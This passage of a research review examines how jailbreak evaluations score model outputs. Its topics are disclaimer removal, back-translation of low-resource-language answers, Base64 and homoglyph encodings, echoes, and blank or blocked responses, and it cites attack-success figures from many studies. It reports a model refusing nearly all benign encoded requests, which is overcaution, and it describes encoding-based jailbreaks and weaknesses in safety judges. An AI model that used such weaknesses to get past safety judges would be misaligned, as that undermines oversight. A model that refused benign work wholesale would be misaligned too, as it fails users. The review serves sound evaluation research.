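One possible fix, given these results, is to delete apologies and disclaimers before judging, which can correct a judge's error. The human raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it largely complied, even with disclaimers. By that standard, a judge is wrong if it rates harmful advice as safe because the response says "for educational purposes only".

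But the same deletion can remove real evidence of refusal. Suppose a model writes "I can't help with that. Try asking the office manager for a biscuit." If the cleaning code deletes the first sentence, keyword matching finds no refusal and counts the attack as a success. If a prompted judge is asked whether the model refused, the clearest evidence that it did is also missing from the text the judge is given.

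A rule that checks one sentence at a time can't reliably separate these cases. Kakkar and colleagues give the example of a warning that an activity is illegal, which expresses real caution before a refusal but only disguises compliance before harmful instructions. Because the wording is the same, telling the two apart requires interpreting the rest of the text, which is the judge's task.

Disclaimers can help a judge detect harmful responses. *Style Over Substance* found that adding a closing warning led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful responses that it had missed, while it still flagged every one it had caught before. An opening disclaimer had the same effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 for 10 responses. Removing disclaimers might therefore make these judges miss more harmful responses.

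None of these experiments measured the effect of removing disclaimers that the model wrote itself. Removing them is not the exact reverse of adding text to a finished response, because a model that writes a disclaimer may also give vaguer advice. No published study seems to have scored the same outputs with and without each cleaning step, so the typical effect of cleaning on ASR remains unknown.

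Changing the judge's instructions is usually safer than deleting text. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's errors about twelvefold in the refusal test and left the response intact. Researchers who still want to remove disclaimers can score each saved response with and without them, then read by hand the responses whose labels change.

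## Translating responses before judging

Researchers can translate a model's non-English answers into English for an English judge (back-translation) or give the original answers to a judge that can process the language (direct judging). This choice can change the measured attack success rate (ASR) even though the model's output is the same. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) scored the same 163 Igbo answers both ways with one judge, which labelled 46.6% harmful in Igbo and 57.1% harmful in English translation.

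### Errors from the translator and from the judge

A judge can label back-translated text correctly and still be wrong about what the model wrote. Suppose the model answers the biscuit request in Welsh that a Welsh speaker could hardly follow, with the words for "towel", "lid" and "quiet" in no clear order. Translation software tends to produce fluent sentences, so it might return "Wrap the lid in a towel to keep it quiet", and the judge would count the response as a success.

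Translation can also remove harmful detail. If the Welsh answer explains how to use the tea towel but the English translation only says "cover the tin", the StrongREJECT score could fall below the threshold, as it would if the judge's input limit had cut off the advice.

Such losses are probably more common in languages with little training data. Nawal and colleagues used language models to translate 296 harmful requests from English. Another model rated 96.6% of the Haitian Creole versions as keeping the full meaning and harmful intent, but only 74.0% of the Igbo ones. Back-translation runs in the opposite direction, but answers are usually longer than requests, so there is more to mistranslate.

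A general language model used as a translator may also refuse to translate harmful text. The judge would then receive the translator's refusal and could score it as the tested model's. Such refusals seem rare when the text is a request, since GPT-4o declined only one of 300 harmful requests that Zhou and colleagues gave it to translate into Chinese. Detailed harmful text may be refused or blocked more often. When Nawal and colleagues translated web pages that directly assist with harmful acts, the provider's policy filter blocked a small number, which they had to translate with a second model.

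Judging responses in their original language avoids translation errors but depends on how well the judge understands that language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared three judges' labels with human labels of whether models had complied with requests for misinformation. Agreement typically exceeded 85% but was notably lower and more variable for Igbo. General language ability is also a poor guide to choosing a judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that a model's score on a multilingual knowledge test did not predict how well it judged safety in the same language.

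### Low-resource languages under three judges

One of the eight attacks in the study by Nguyen and colleagues translated each request into four low-resource languages, which have little text available for training: Scottish Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. The researchers translated the answers back into English with googletrans, a software library for Google Translate, and used the best-scoring of the four answers to each request. The table shows how many of the 50 requests each judge counted as successes.

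| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | Total out of 150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword matching | 46 | 50 | 48 | 144 (96.0%) |
| Classifier judge | 25 | 40 | 29 | 94 (62.7%) |
| Prompted judge | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 (2.7%) |

The attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the prompted judge. The researchers reviewed the 50 Vicuna answers that the separate scoring model had picked for the classifier and found that 31 were echoes, which only translated the request back into English. One echo was a garbled version of a request for a letter of false accusations to someone's employer. Vicuna had probably treated the prompts as translation tasks.

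These echoes account for much of the classifier's score. It counted 40 of the 50 Vicuna answers as successes, but only 19 of the 50 were not echoes, so at least 21 of the 40 successes must have been echoes.

An English refusal list would find no match in an untranslated Zulu answer, even a clear refusal, so keyword matching would count the refusal as a success. Back-translation solves only part of this problem, because a translated refusal may not use the listed wording. For example, "It is not possible for me to give help" contains neither "I cannot" nor "I'm sorry". Some refusals are also indirect in the original language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which describes a joint test by government AI institutes, reports that models avoided direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would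 seem impolite.

Even a perfect refusal list in every language would have missed the echoes, and one echo among the four answers to a request was enough to count as a success.

The 93-point gap between keyword matching and the prompted judge comes from differences in how they scored translated output and how each procedure selected answers. It does not measure the effect of back-translation, because the researchers did not also score the untranslated answers. Back-translation may not have changed the Vicuna echoes at all, since the model had probably written them in English.

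### Opposite choices in two studies

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models in 18 languages, using the WildGuard classifier as judge. They translated non-English answers into English before judging them because WildGuard is less reliable in other languages. They counted an answer as a success if WildGuard did not label it a refusal.

To guard against broken output, Ifebi and colleagues discarded answers that were shorter than 20 characters or contained too many invalid characters. They also discarded answers when language-detection software had low confidence or found neither English nor the language of the request. Nearly all answers passed, which they took as confirmation that differences in attack success rate reflected real safety failures.

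The filter can't support that conclusion. An echo in fluent English passes all its tests and can count as a success because it isn't a refusal. On translated requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 97% for Zulu and 98% for Scottish Gaelic. In the Nguyen study, the attack used both languages and had a similar ASR of 96% under keyword matching, but 2.7% under the prompted judge. The models differ, so the Minionese successes may still have been genuine, but the Minionese success rule could not distinguish them from echoes. The filter also examined the answers in their original language, so it did not test the quality of the back-translation.

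In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) instead judged responses without translating them, because this had been more accurate in their preliminary experiments. They tested six models in ten languages and had GPT-4o label the answers as safe, unsafe or invalid.

They then asked native speakers to label 100 answers in each language except Swahili, for which they found no annotator. They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

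| Language | Alpha |
|---|---:|
| English | 0.86 |
| Spanish | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.76 |
| German, Korean, Telugu | 0.72 |
| Arabic, Turkish | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 0.70 |

Atil and colleagues present these figures as verification of the labels, but describe them as agreement between annotators. This agreement suggests the labels are reasonably clear in all nine languages. It does not show how often GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators, or whether GPT-4o would have done worse on translations.

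In one case, both studies sent AdvBench requests translated into Swahili to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with no other jailbreak and at temperature 0. Ifebi and colleagues report an ASR of 96%, and Atil and colleagues report 36%. The studies used different numbers of requests (385 and 520), and their translations may have differed, but the most likely cause of such a large gap is how each study defined success. An incoherent or irrelevant answer can count as a success in *Minionese*, while Atil and colleagues could label it invalid and exclude it from the unsafe rate.

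Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, provide evidence that unrelated or invalid answers are common enough to matter. They labelled answers by hand as safe, harmful, or unrelated and invalid. In their test of single translated requests, language significantly affected which label an answer received (p < 0.001), but the effect was no longer significant when they merged the unrelated answers with the safe ones (p = 0.089). Much of the difference between languages therefore came from how often the models produced nonsense or missed the point. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success would make that difference look like a difference in safety.

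### Back-translation before an input judge

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, tested back-translation on a judge that screens requests before a model answers them. Their system used English documents containing invented personal details to answer questions. For each of five languages, they sent 300 requests that tried to extract those details. The table shows how many the judge blocked.

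| Language of request | Judged directly | Judged after back-translation |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Chinese | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| German | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Arabic | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| Swahili | 76.7% | 71.3% |

The judge blocked slightly fewer Swahili requests after they were translated into English. Translation should have helped if the judge had missed them only because it couldn't understand Swahili. However, the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, did the translation into Swahili, the translation back and the judging. The first translation may have removed the harmful intent, which back-translation could not restore. There is some evidence of this, since the model had reduced many of the direct requests in Chinese, German and Swahili to fragments of under 30 characters. The second translation may also have lost meaning, or the judge may have been weak on text from its own model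 family.

Mistral-7B, a judge from another model family, blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 requests without back-translation, including at least 298 of the 300 in Swahili. This suggests that the Swahili requests still contained enough information for a judge to block them. However, the researchers did not send Mistral harmless requests, so it might have blocked almost anything. The study also covers requests, and its results may not carry over to judging answers, which are often longer and give a judge more evidence.

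### The same answers judged both ways

Nawal and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of back-translation on harmfulness scores. They studied ten models that could retrieve a web page before answering a harmful request. The request was in the language shown below in one experiment, and in English with an instruction to answer in that language in the other. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 in the original language, then scored an English translation by NLLB, an open translation model, using the same instructions. Scores of 3 or more counted as harmful in both cases.

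| Language | Experiment | Answers | Harmful in original | Harmful in translation | Same verdict |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Igbo | Translated request | 163 | 46.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |
| Swahili | Translated request | 148 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Lao | Translated request | 75 | 49.3% | 58.7% | 82.7% |
| Haitian Creole | Translated request | 76 | 48.7% | 51.3% | 94.7% |
| Igbo | English request | 169 | 47.9% | 57.4% | 85.8% |
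| Swahili | English request | 171 | 49.7% | 49.1% | 90.1% |

Translation raised the share of harmful verdicts in five of the six rows, significantly so in a statistical sense in both Igbo rows and the first Swahili row. Many of the changed verdicts were borderline. When the researchers counted only scores of 4 or more as harmful, the verdicts with and without translation matched for about 90% to 95% of the Igbo and Swahili answers.

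The increase has two plausible explanations. GPT-4o may have missed harm in Igbo that it recognised in English, in which case back-translation made the measurement more accurate. Or the translator may have turned muddled Igbo into usable advice, which would have made the measurement less accurate. The study has human labels for English, Chinese and Hindi but not for Igbo or Swahili, so both remain possible. Another judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled fewer of the untranslated answers harmful than GPT-4o did. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o having missed a lot of harm in these languages, because Gemini may be more lenient.

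The choice of translator mattered about as much as the decision to translate. The researchers retranslated a smaller set of answers with Microsoft's Azure service. For answers to Igbo requests, the verdict on the Azure translation matched the verdict on the original 72.6% of the time, and matched the verdict on the NLLB translation equally often. All three verdicts agreed for only 60.3% of the answers. Nawal and colleagues conclude that consistency across the two translators supports the stability of the labels, but this overstates the agreement for Igbo.

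These figures also don't provide a correction that other researchers could apply. In the first Igbo row, translation changed 31 of 87 harmless verdicts to harmful (36%) and 14 of 76 harmful verdicts to harmless (18%). Nawal and colleagues had chosen the sample so that each verdict was about equally common. If the same rates held for a model whose direct ASR was 80%, back-translation would lower it:

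$$0.80 \times 0.82 + 0.20 \times 0.36 \approx 0.73$$

At these rates, back-translation raises an ASR below about 66% and lowers one above it. The real rates probably vary between models, but the example shows that the direction of the effect can depend on how often the model gives harmful answers.

Two studies of qualities other than harmfulness suggest that translating responses before judging affects scores less in languages with more training data. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) scored how strongly models supported government measures that restrict rights. In most languages, scores from English translations closely matched scores from the originals. In Zulu, judging the English translations shifted the average towards support and produced more extreme scores, which the paper attributes to a possible loss of information in translation.

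Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked a judge which of two answers was more helpful, in 2,700 comparisons in Chinese, Korean and Thai. Back-translating the answers changed the average win rate of the safety-trained models only from 58.7% to 58.1%. The correlation between the individual results was 0.78, so many comparisons changed, but the changes mostly cancelled out. This rules out a large effect on the study's averages, but it doesn't show that harmfulness verdicts would be equally stable, or that the label on any one answer is stable.

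### Consistency across languages

A judge should give the same verdict to the same answer in any language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested this with five judge models on matching answers in 25 languages. The tasks included answering questions, solving maths problems and summarising, but none concerned safety. Agreement between languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters), averaged only about 0.3. It was particularly poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training clearly improved it.

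That average makes the judges look more erratic than some of them were. Fu and Liu used only reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct", and kappa is low when one label dominates. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 labelled 97.7% of answers correct, and kappa was 0.14. Chance agreement is already 95.4% with labels that lopsided, so its verdicts in different languages must have matched about 96% of the time. But low kappa also reflected real inconsistency in some cases. Llama-3.3 labelled only 54% of reference translations correct, also with a kappa near 0.15, which implies that its verdicts in two languages matched only about 58% of the time.

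In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated English answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and asked six judges whether each version was safe. For answers to requests about violence and other overt harms, each judge's verdicts matched across languages 85% to 97% of the time. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, the range was 80% to 100%. The judge with 100% had given every answer the same label, so its consistency isn't evidence of accuracy.

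These tests start from good English or reference text, but models often write poor text in low-resource languages. Vij and colleagues found more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in the other languages they tested. A judge that is consistent on clean translations may be less reliable on such text, so researchers also need to compare its ratings with human ratings of answers that models wrote. *IndicSafe* (2026) did this for South Asian languages with 18 bilingual annotators and 3,000 answers. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators averaged a kappa of 0.63 across languages. This is substantial agreement, but the remaining errors could be as large as many of the effects under study.

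### What a clean experiment would need

A clean test would start with saved answers from several models, including refusals, echoes and incoherent text. The same judge would score each original answer and at least two independent translations of it, using the same instructions and threshold. It would also score each original twice, so that researchers don't mistake random variation in its scores for an effect of translation.

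Bilingual annotators would label the original answers without seeing the translations or the judge's verdicts. They would need a separate label for unusable text, so that incoherent answers don't count as refusals or harmful help. The test should also include both an English-centred classifier such as WildGuard and a multilingual prompted judge. Back-translation may well help the classifier and harm the prompted judge. If so, Ifebi and Atil could both have chosen correctly for their own judges.

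Researchers could separate the translator's errors from the judge's by translating English answers into Igbo and back, then having the judge score both the original and back-translated versions. Both versions would be in English, so any change in scores beyond the judge's usual noise would come from translation. Two translations would probably introduce more errors than one, so the result would be an upper estimate of the effect of a single translation.

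The samples would have to be larger than those used so far. The 163 Igbo answers give an increase of 10.4 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if they are treated as a simple random sample. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 1,100 answers per language.

Bilingual readers could find out which procedure is more accurate by labelling only the answers whose verdicts changed, because the rest affect both procedures' accuracy equally. In the Igbo sample, only 45 verdicts changed, so labelling those answers could show whether back-translation corrected more verdicts than it spoiled.

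## Deciphering encoded responses

Deciphering a Base64 response should be easier than back-translation, because a short program can compute the one correct reading, while good translators can disagree about a sentence. Errors still occur because models make mistakes when they write in an encoding and some judges invent a meaning for text they can't read.

Testers use encodings to check whether a model's refusal training still works when the text looks unfamiliar. Some encode only the request, while others ask the model to encode its answer. Of the four Base64 jailbreaks in StrongREJECT, two include an instruction to answer in Base64, one includes an instruction not to, and one includes neither. Models don't always follow these instructions, so researchers can't tell from the request alone whether an answer needs deciphering.

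### One word, three procedures

In Base64, the word "towel" is `dG93ZWw=`. A researcher can give the judge this raw string, or first decipher it with a program or a language model. The table shows what the program and the language model might each produce when the model under test writes the word correctly, makes a mistake or answers in plain English.

| Response | Program | Language model (likely result) |
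|---|---|---|
| `dG93ZWw=` (correct) | towel | towel |
| `dG93Zmw=` (one wrong character) | towfl | towel |
| `dG9ZWw=` (one character missing) | toY[ or an error | towel, or a different word |
| wrap (plain English) | Unreadable characters | wrap |

Correcting "towfl" to "towel" does little harm, since a person would probably guess the word too. A missing character is more serious because it shifts everything after it, so one early omission can make the rest of a long answer unreadable. A language model might fill the gap with plausible advice that the tested model never gave, especially if it also receives the question about opening a biscuit tin quietly. A decoding program doesn't make such repairs, but running it on every response can garble answers that were already readable, as the last row shows.

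If the judge receives a response that is still encoded, keyword matching counts it as a success even if the deciphered text is a refusal, and a classifier may not recognise the harm. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested requests rather than responses in *Unread or Unenforced?* and found that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful requests in any true cipher.

A prompted judge's instructions may determine whether an encoded answer can count as harmful. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) uses HarmBench's scoring instructions, which require a harmful answer to be in English or easy for English speakers to recognise. Under that rule, a raw Base64 answer counts as harmless even if the judge can read it. The researchers also added a rule that an echo doesn't count as a success.

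These choices can change the ASR over requests considerably. Suppose a test of 100 requests produces 60 plain refusals and 40 Base64 responses. Of the Base64 responses, 20 are refusals, 10 contain harmful advice and 10 are too garbled to use. Keyword matching on the raw text gives an ASR of 40%, while a judge that treats unreadable text as harmless gives 0%. An accurate judge that receives the program's output gives 10%. If a language model repairs all 10 garbled responses into usable advice, the same judge gives 20%.

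The order of operations matters too. Code often converts responses to lower case before keyword matching, but doing this before deciphering destroys a Base64 response, because Base64 distinguishes capital letters from small ones. Base64 also uses four characters for every three characters of plain English, so if the code cuts a response to 4,000 characters before deciphering it, the judge receives only 3,000 characters of the answer.

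### StrongREJECT's instruction to human raters

In 2024, Souly and colleagues told their human raters that a long, incomprehensible string was probably a failed Base64 answer, and to penalise it heavily because the user could get no useful information from it. But they allowed raters to use a deciphering website, since a user who had asked for Base64 could be expected to try to decipher the answer.

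Under this instruction, ratings measure what a user with an ordinary tool could learn from the answer, which is a sensible standard, but they depend on raters making the effort to decode it. Five people rated each response and the researchers used the median, so if three raters skipped the website, a good encoded answer could get the same score as gibberish.

The written instructions for StrongREJECT's prompted judge don't mention encoded text, so researchers who use them have to decide whether to decipher responses before scoring them.

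### Restoring text without the original request

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They were testing Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests and answers, and some of their jailbreaks could produce answers in Base64, a cipher or another language. They converted such answers to plain English in two steps before grading them.

In the first step, a language model receives the prompt that produced the answer, but not the answer. It writes instructions for deciphering any answer to that prompt, and these include any table of letter or word substitutions from the prompt. The instructions must not describe what the answer should contain.

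In the second step, a language model receives the instructions and the answer, but not the prompt. It rewrites the answer in plain English without adding, removing or correcting any content, even if the instructions tell it to. If the answer is already in plain English, as a refusal often is, the model must leave it unchanged. A judge then compares the restored text with a list of topics that a harmful answer would usually cover.

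Passing the substitution table to the second model matters because that model probably couldn't work out the table itself. *Rashid* (2026) asked a language model to decipher, without the key, text in which each letter stood for another. The model failed even with explicit instructions and often guessed the wrong language. English text would be easier, but an answer of a few sentences gives little evidence for working out a whole alphabet.

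Withholding the prompt probably also limits repairs, since a model without the question has less information for filling gaps. But neither model has access to tools, so the second has to decode Base64 itself, and it may correct mistakes even when told not to. A program is better for standard encodings such as Base64. The two-step procedure is more useful for answers that no ready-made program can decipher, such as those that combine a made-up code with another language.

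### Judges that invent a reading

*PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang et al., 2026) describes a model that was asked to give a person's taxpayer number in Base64. It answered `QWxhZGRpbjpvcGVuIHNlc2FtZQ==`, which decodes to "Aladdin:open sesame" and discloses nothing about anyone. The string is a standard example in web documentation, so the model had probably memorised it.

Several judges nevertheless classified it as a disclosure. In its explanation, the AprielGuard classifier gave the deciphered string as "123456789" and described it as resembling a taxpayer number. Qwen2.5-7B's output described the string as "likely" to be the person's number. Granite Guardian's output counted even an encoded number as a disclosure but included no check of whether the string contained one.

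A judge based on DeepSeek-R1 correctly found no disclosure, but only because it assumed the number was still encoded. It would presumably have given the same verdict on a real taxpayer number.

Researchers can catch an invented decoding by re-encoding it and comparing the result with the original response. AprielGuard decoded a model's 28-character Base64 response as "123456789", which encodes to only 12 characters, so the decoding couldn't have been correct.

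In another case, AprielGuard misread an encoded request for someone's loan record as a request for bomb-making instructions. The tested model had answered with bomb-making instructions, so AprielGuard may have inferred the request from the answer. That would hide that the tested model had answered a different question.

These are selected examples, so they show that judges sometimes invent readings but not how often. Larger judges would probably read such short strings correctly. Nakka and colleagues propose an agent that can call other judges and deciphering programs. On 350 responses, its verdicts matched human labels 81% of the time, compared with 80% for the best single prompted judge, and a stronger underlying model raised the agent's agreement to 85%. The small improvement doesn't measure the value of deciphering, because most of the jailbreaks in the study didn't use encodings. The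 agent also cost about 15 times as much per response as a single judge without tools, whereas a Base64 program costs almost nothing.

### Models that can't read the request

A model that can't read an encoded request is unlikely to give harmful help with it, so it can look safe. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving such results out. None of the models it tested could read ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet ("towel" becomes "gbjry"), so the paper reports no ROT13 scores. It also excludes Llama-3.1-8B, which couldn't read Base64, from the Base64 test.

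As a different check, Sharma and colleagues removed any jailbreak prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. If even that model gave no harmful answer, the lack of one from the protected model would be weak evidence of its safety.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether four models could read encoded text by asking them to decipher and restate it. All four failed to read Base64, including Qwen2.5-7B, one of the judges that misread the Aladdin string. Mistral-7B couldn't read text in bold mathematical letters, yet the judge recorded a refusal for every request in that form, harmful or benign.

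### What the two judges counted

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 benign requests on matching themes. They sent the requests in plain English and in several encodings, with a sentence announcing the encoding. Their main encoding replaced some letters with Cyrillic lookalikes (homoglyphs). They encoded only the requests, but many answers repeated the encoded text, so the judges still saw it.

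The researchers used one prompted judge to detect successful jailbreaks and another to detect refusals. The jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of responses to the plain benign requests as successful jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the share it flagged was within one percentage point of the share of non-refusals.

Zhang and colleagues therefore call the judge a "non-refusal detector", a description that fits the harmful requests better than the benign ones. The models refused only 1% to 16% of the plain benign requests, so a judge that flagged every non-refusal would have flagged 84% to 99% of the responses to them. The judge was still far too inaccurate to measure harm, and the researchers report no attack success rates.

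The refusal judge worked well on plain English, but under its instructions, an echo of the request or an irrelevant answer counted as a refusal. When the researchers gave it 1,500 encoded requests in place of answers, it labelled all of them refusals. But adding the encoded request to the end of a real answer changed refusal rates by at most 9 points.

The judge was following its instructions, so the problem is the definition of a refusal. Two models from other families relabelled a sample of 200 responses. Their labels imply that 49% or 63% of the responses the judge labelled as refusals, depending on the model, were echoes or irrelevant answers rather than refusals in the ordinary sense.

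### Three ways to count an echo

Researchers can drop echoes, count them as refusals or count them as non-refusals. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests, answers 20 and echoes 30. The refusal rate is 71% if the researcher drops the echoes, 80% if the researcher counts them as refusals and 50% if the researcher counts them as non-refusals. If every non-refusal counts as a success, the attack success rate is 29%, 20% or 50%, respectively.

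Zhang and colleagues compared these treatments using the "harm gap", the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for the final version of Tülu-3. Full-width text uses wide versions of ordinary letters, and zero-width text has invisible characters between the letters.

| Encoding | Responses without echoes (harmful, benign) | Judge's own labels | Echoes dropped | Echoes as refusals | Echoes as non-refusals |
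|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Homoglyph | 98, 94 | 46 | 45 | 42 | 46 |
| Full-width | 22, 25 | 42 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Zero-width | 33, 26 | 46 | 69 | 17 | 24 |

How echoes are treated hardly matters for homoglyphs, because there were few echoes. For zero-width text, the gap ranges from 17 to 69 points depending on the treatment, even though the model's responses are the same.

Some of the "echoes" were probably real answers. In the full-width test, the echo detector flagged 75 of the 100 benign responses, but the refusal judge labelled only 31 as refusals, so at least 44 of the flagged responses were not labelled refusals. Many of these may have restated the request and then answered it, in which case dropping them would discard valid data. Zhang and colleagues note a similar problem in a test with unencoded text, where their detector couldn't distinguish a quotation of the request from a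 true echo.

To decide which results to trust, the researchers recalculated each harm gap without the echoes. They accepted the original figure if the gap changed by less than half the width of its 95% confidence interval. For Llama with homoglyphs, the gap changed by 0.2 points, below the limit of 2.8. The homoglyph results passed on all four models, but four of the nine results for successive training stages of Tülu-3 failed.

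This screen catches many distorted results, but not all. For an intermediate version of Tülu-3 on full-width text, removing the echoes reduced the gap from 29 to 18 points. The result passed because the change was within the limit of about 13 points, even though only about a quarter of the responses remained and the gap was just 6 or 4 points under the other two treatments. Comparing all three would have exposed the problem. The researchers acknowledge that the screen also tended to reject results with larger gaps, which could bias the set of encodings that remain.

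### The benign control group

Llama refused 99% of harmful requests written with homoglyphs, and Qwen refused 91%. Llama also refused 99% of benign requests written the same way, compared with 30% for Qwen. Llama was refusing almost everything in that form, while Qwen was still distinguishing between harmful and benign requests. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this difference and made Llama look slightly safer.

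When the researchers announced an encoding but left the benign requests in plain English, Llama refused 83% of them, up from 10% without the announcement, so the encoding itself was not the main reason for Llama's behaviour. Comparing only plain and encoded requests would have made the altered letters seem responsible for the whole change. For Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference.

One could argue that refusing all text in Cyrillic lookalikes may be good policy because few legitimate users write that way, but Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. A low ASR for Llama would be accurate, because the model rarely gave harmful help. The benign requests show whether the ASR is low because the model recognised the harm or merely because it reacted to the format.

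### Why broken tests tend to look reassuring

Zhang and colleagues found twelve defects in their own evaluation and judged that the six in the table made models look safer than the evidence justified.

| Defect | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No plain-English baseline | Nobody could tell whether a high refusal rate was unusual for the model |
| No benign requests | Refusing everything looked like recognising harm |
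| Echoes counted as refusals | Failing to answer looked like declining to help |
| Missing measurements recorded as "no" | "Not measured" looked like "the model didn't read the request" |
| Overly strict test of reading ability | A single wrong word could make a correct reading count as a failure; 328 verdicts later changed |
| Echo screen not applied to some results | Distorted refusal rates stayed in the analysis |

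Only the jailbreak judge clearly erred in the other direction, exaggerating the success of attacks. Three defects affected a separate attempt to detect harmful content in the models' internal activations. The detector could rely on a difference in length between harmful and benign requests, it passed a significance test on encodings the models couldn't read, and the researchers had tested it on the same requests they used to build it. The remaining two defects were gaps in the records. The researchers hadn't initially checked whether models could read the benign requests, and they had saved individual verdicts for only one of three conditions.

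They argue that the tendency towards reassuring errors is structural. A broken safety test often records no successful attacks, so nobody has a reason to look for a bug. The explanation is plausible, but six defects in one team's software can't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

The judge also affects whether a broken response makes the model look safer or more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues measured refusals and counted failures to answer as refusals, so broken responses made the model look safer. Keyword matching would count the same responses as successful attacks.

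## Blank, blocked and filtered responses

Some requests get no verdict because the model returns nothing, the provider's filter blocks the request, the connection times out, or the software can't read the judge's reply. Testers can count such a case as a refusal, drop it or try again.

Suppose a test sends 100 requests, the judge labels 27 responses harmful, and 10 responses are blank. If the tester counts the blanks as refusals, the ASR over requests is 27%. Dropping them gives 27 out of 90, or 30%. If all ten would have been harmful, the rate would be 37%. With *h* harmful responses and *m* missing ones among *n* requests,

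$$\frac{h}{n} \;\le\; \text{ASR} \;\le\; \frac{h+m}{n}$$

provided the judge labelled the other responses correctly. Dropping the blanks amounts to assuming that they would have been harmful as often as the rest, which here means three of the ten. Trying again replaces some of that assumption with data. If eight of the ten requests produce a response on the second attempt and three of those are harmful, the range narrows to between 30% and 32%.

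Keyword matching gives the upper limit by accident unless the code checks for blank responses. A blank contains no refusal phrase, so all ten count as successes.

### Blank outputs and time-outs

A blank response can be a refusal. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models as content moderators, found that OpenAI's GPT-oss models most often refused by returning an empty response. A blank can also come from a technical fault, or from a reasoning model reaching its generation limit before starting its answer. Counting those blanks as refusals makes the model look more cautious than it is.

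Providers usually report why a response stopped, which helps distinguish these cases, but their codes differ. *JudgeSense* (2026) lists "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A program that checks only for Anthropic's code would detect no refusals by other companies' models.

Time-outs and server errors provide almost no evidence about a model's safety, so it makes sense to retry the request. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 simulated break-ins by AI agents, retried Anthropic requests that exceeded the usage limit but recorded other server errors, including those from overloaded servers, as refusals. This can make a model appear more cautious than it is.

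Transmission failures can be frequent, and their rate can vary between models. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a capability benchmark that hides questions in stories, 157 of 600 attempts with Kimi K3 failed in transmission, compared with 50 for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. Dropping them is reasonable if retries don't work, but it could still bias the ASR, because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals and so may time out more often.

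Retrying a refusal in a safety test gives the model another chance to comply, as in best-of-K. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests how well models can carry out security attacks, reran 6 refusals among 648 runs and left them out of its scores. That makes sense in a test of ability, but in a safety test the refusal is the result. Retrying a blank response also gives the model another chance to comply if the blank was a silent refusal, so testers should report how many retries they allowed.

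### Eighteen empty responses from Gemini

In Zhou and colleagues' study of requests that mix languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 18 empty responses, two of them because the provider had blocked the request. Ten of the 18 affected the main analysis, which compared refusal rates when the foreign language was in the instruction with those when it was in the harmful task.

The researchers treated blank responses as missing and dropped a request only from the comparisons its blanks affected. The refusal rate was 5.3 percentage points higher when the foreign language was in the instruction, for both Spanish and Chinese. When they removed all five requests that had any blank in the main analysis, both differences became 5.4 points. The published counts imply that treating the blanks as refusals would have left both at 5.3.

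Counting the blanks as non-refusals, as keyword matching would, raised the differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points, because the blanks in these comparisons came from only one of the two versions of the request. Even a few blanks can therefore distort a small effect. Dropping them or counting them as refusals made little difference here, which readers can confirm because the study reports how many blanks there were and where they occurred.

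### When a provider block counts as safety

If a test evaluates a deployed system (the model plus the provider's filters), a block should count as safe because the user gets no harmful help. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) took this approach in testing five deployed systems with 480 risky biomedical requests. It counted a response as a success if it gave detailed technical information.

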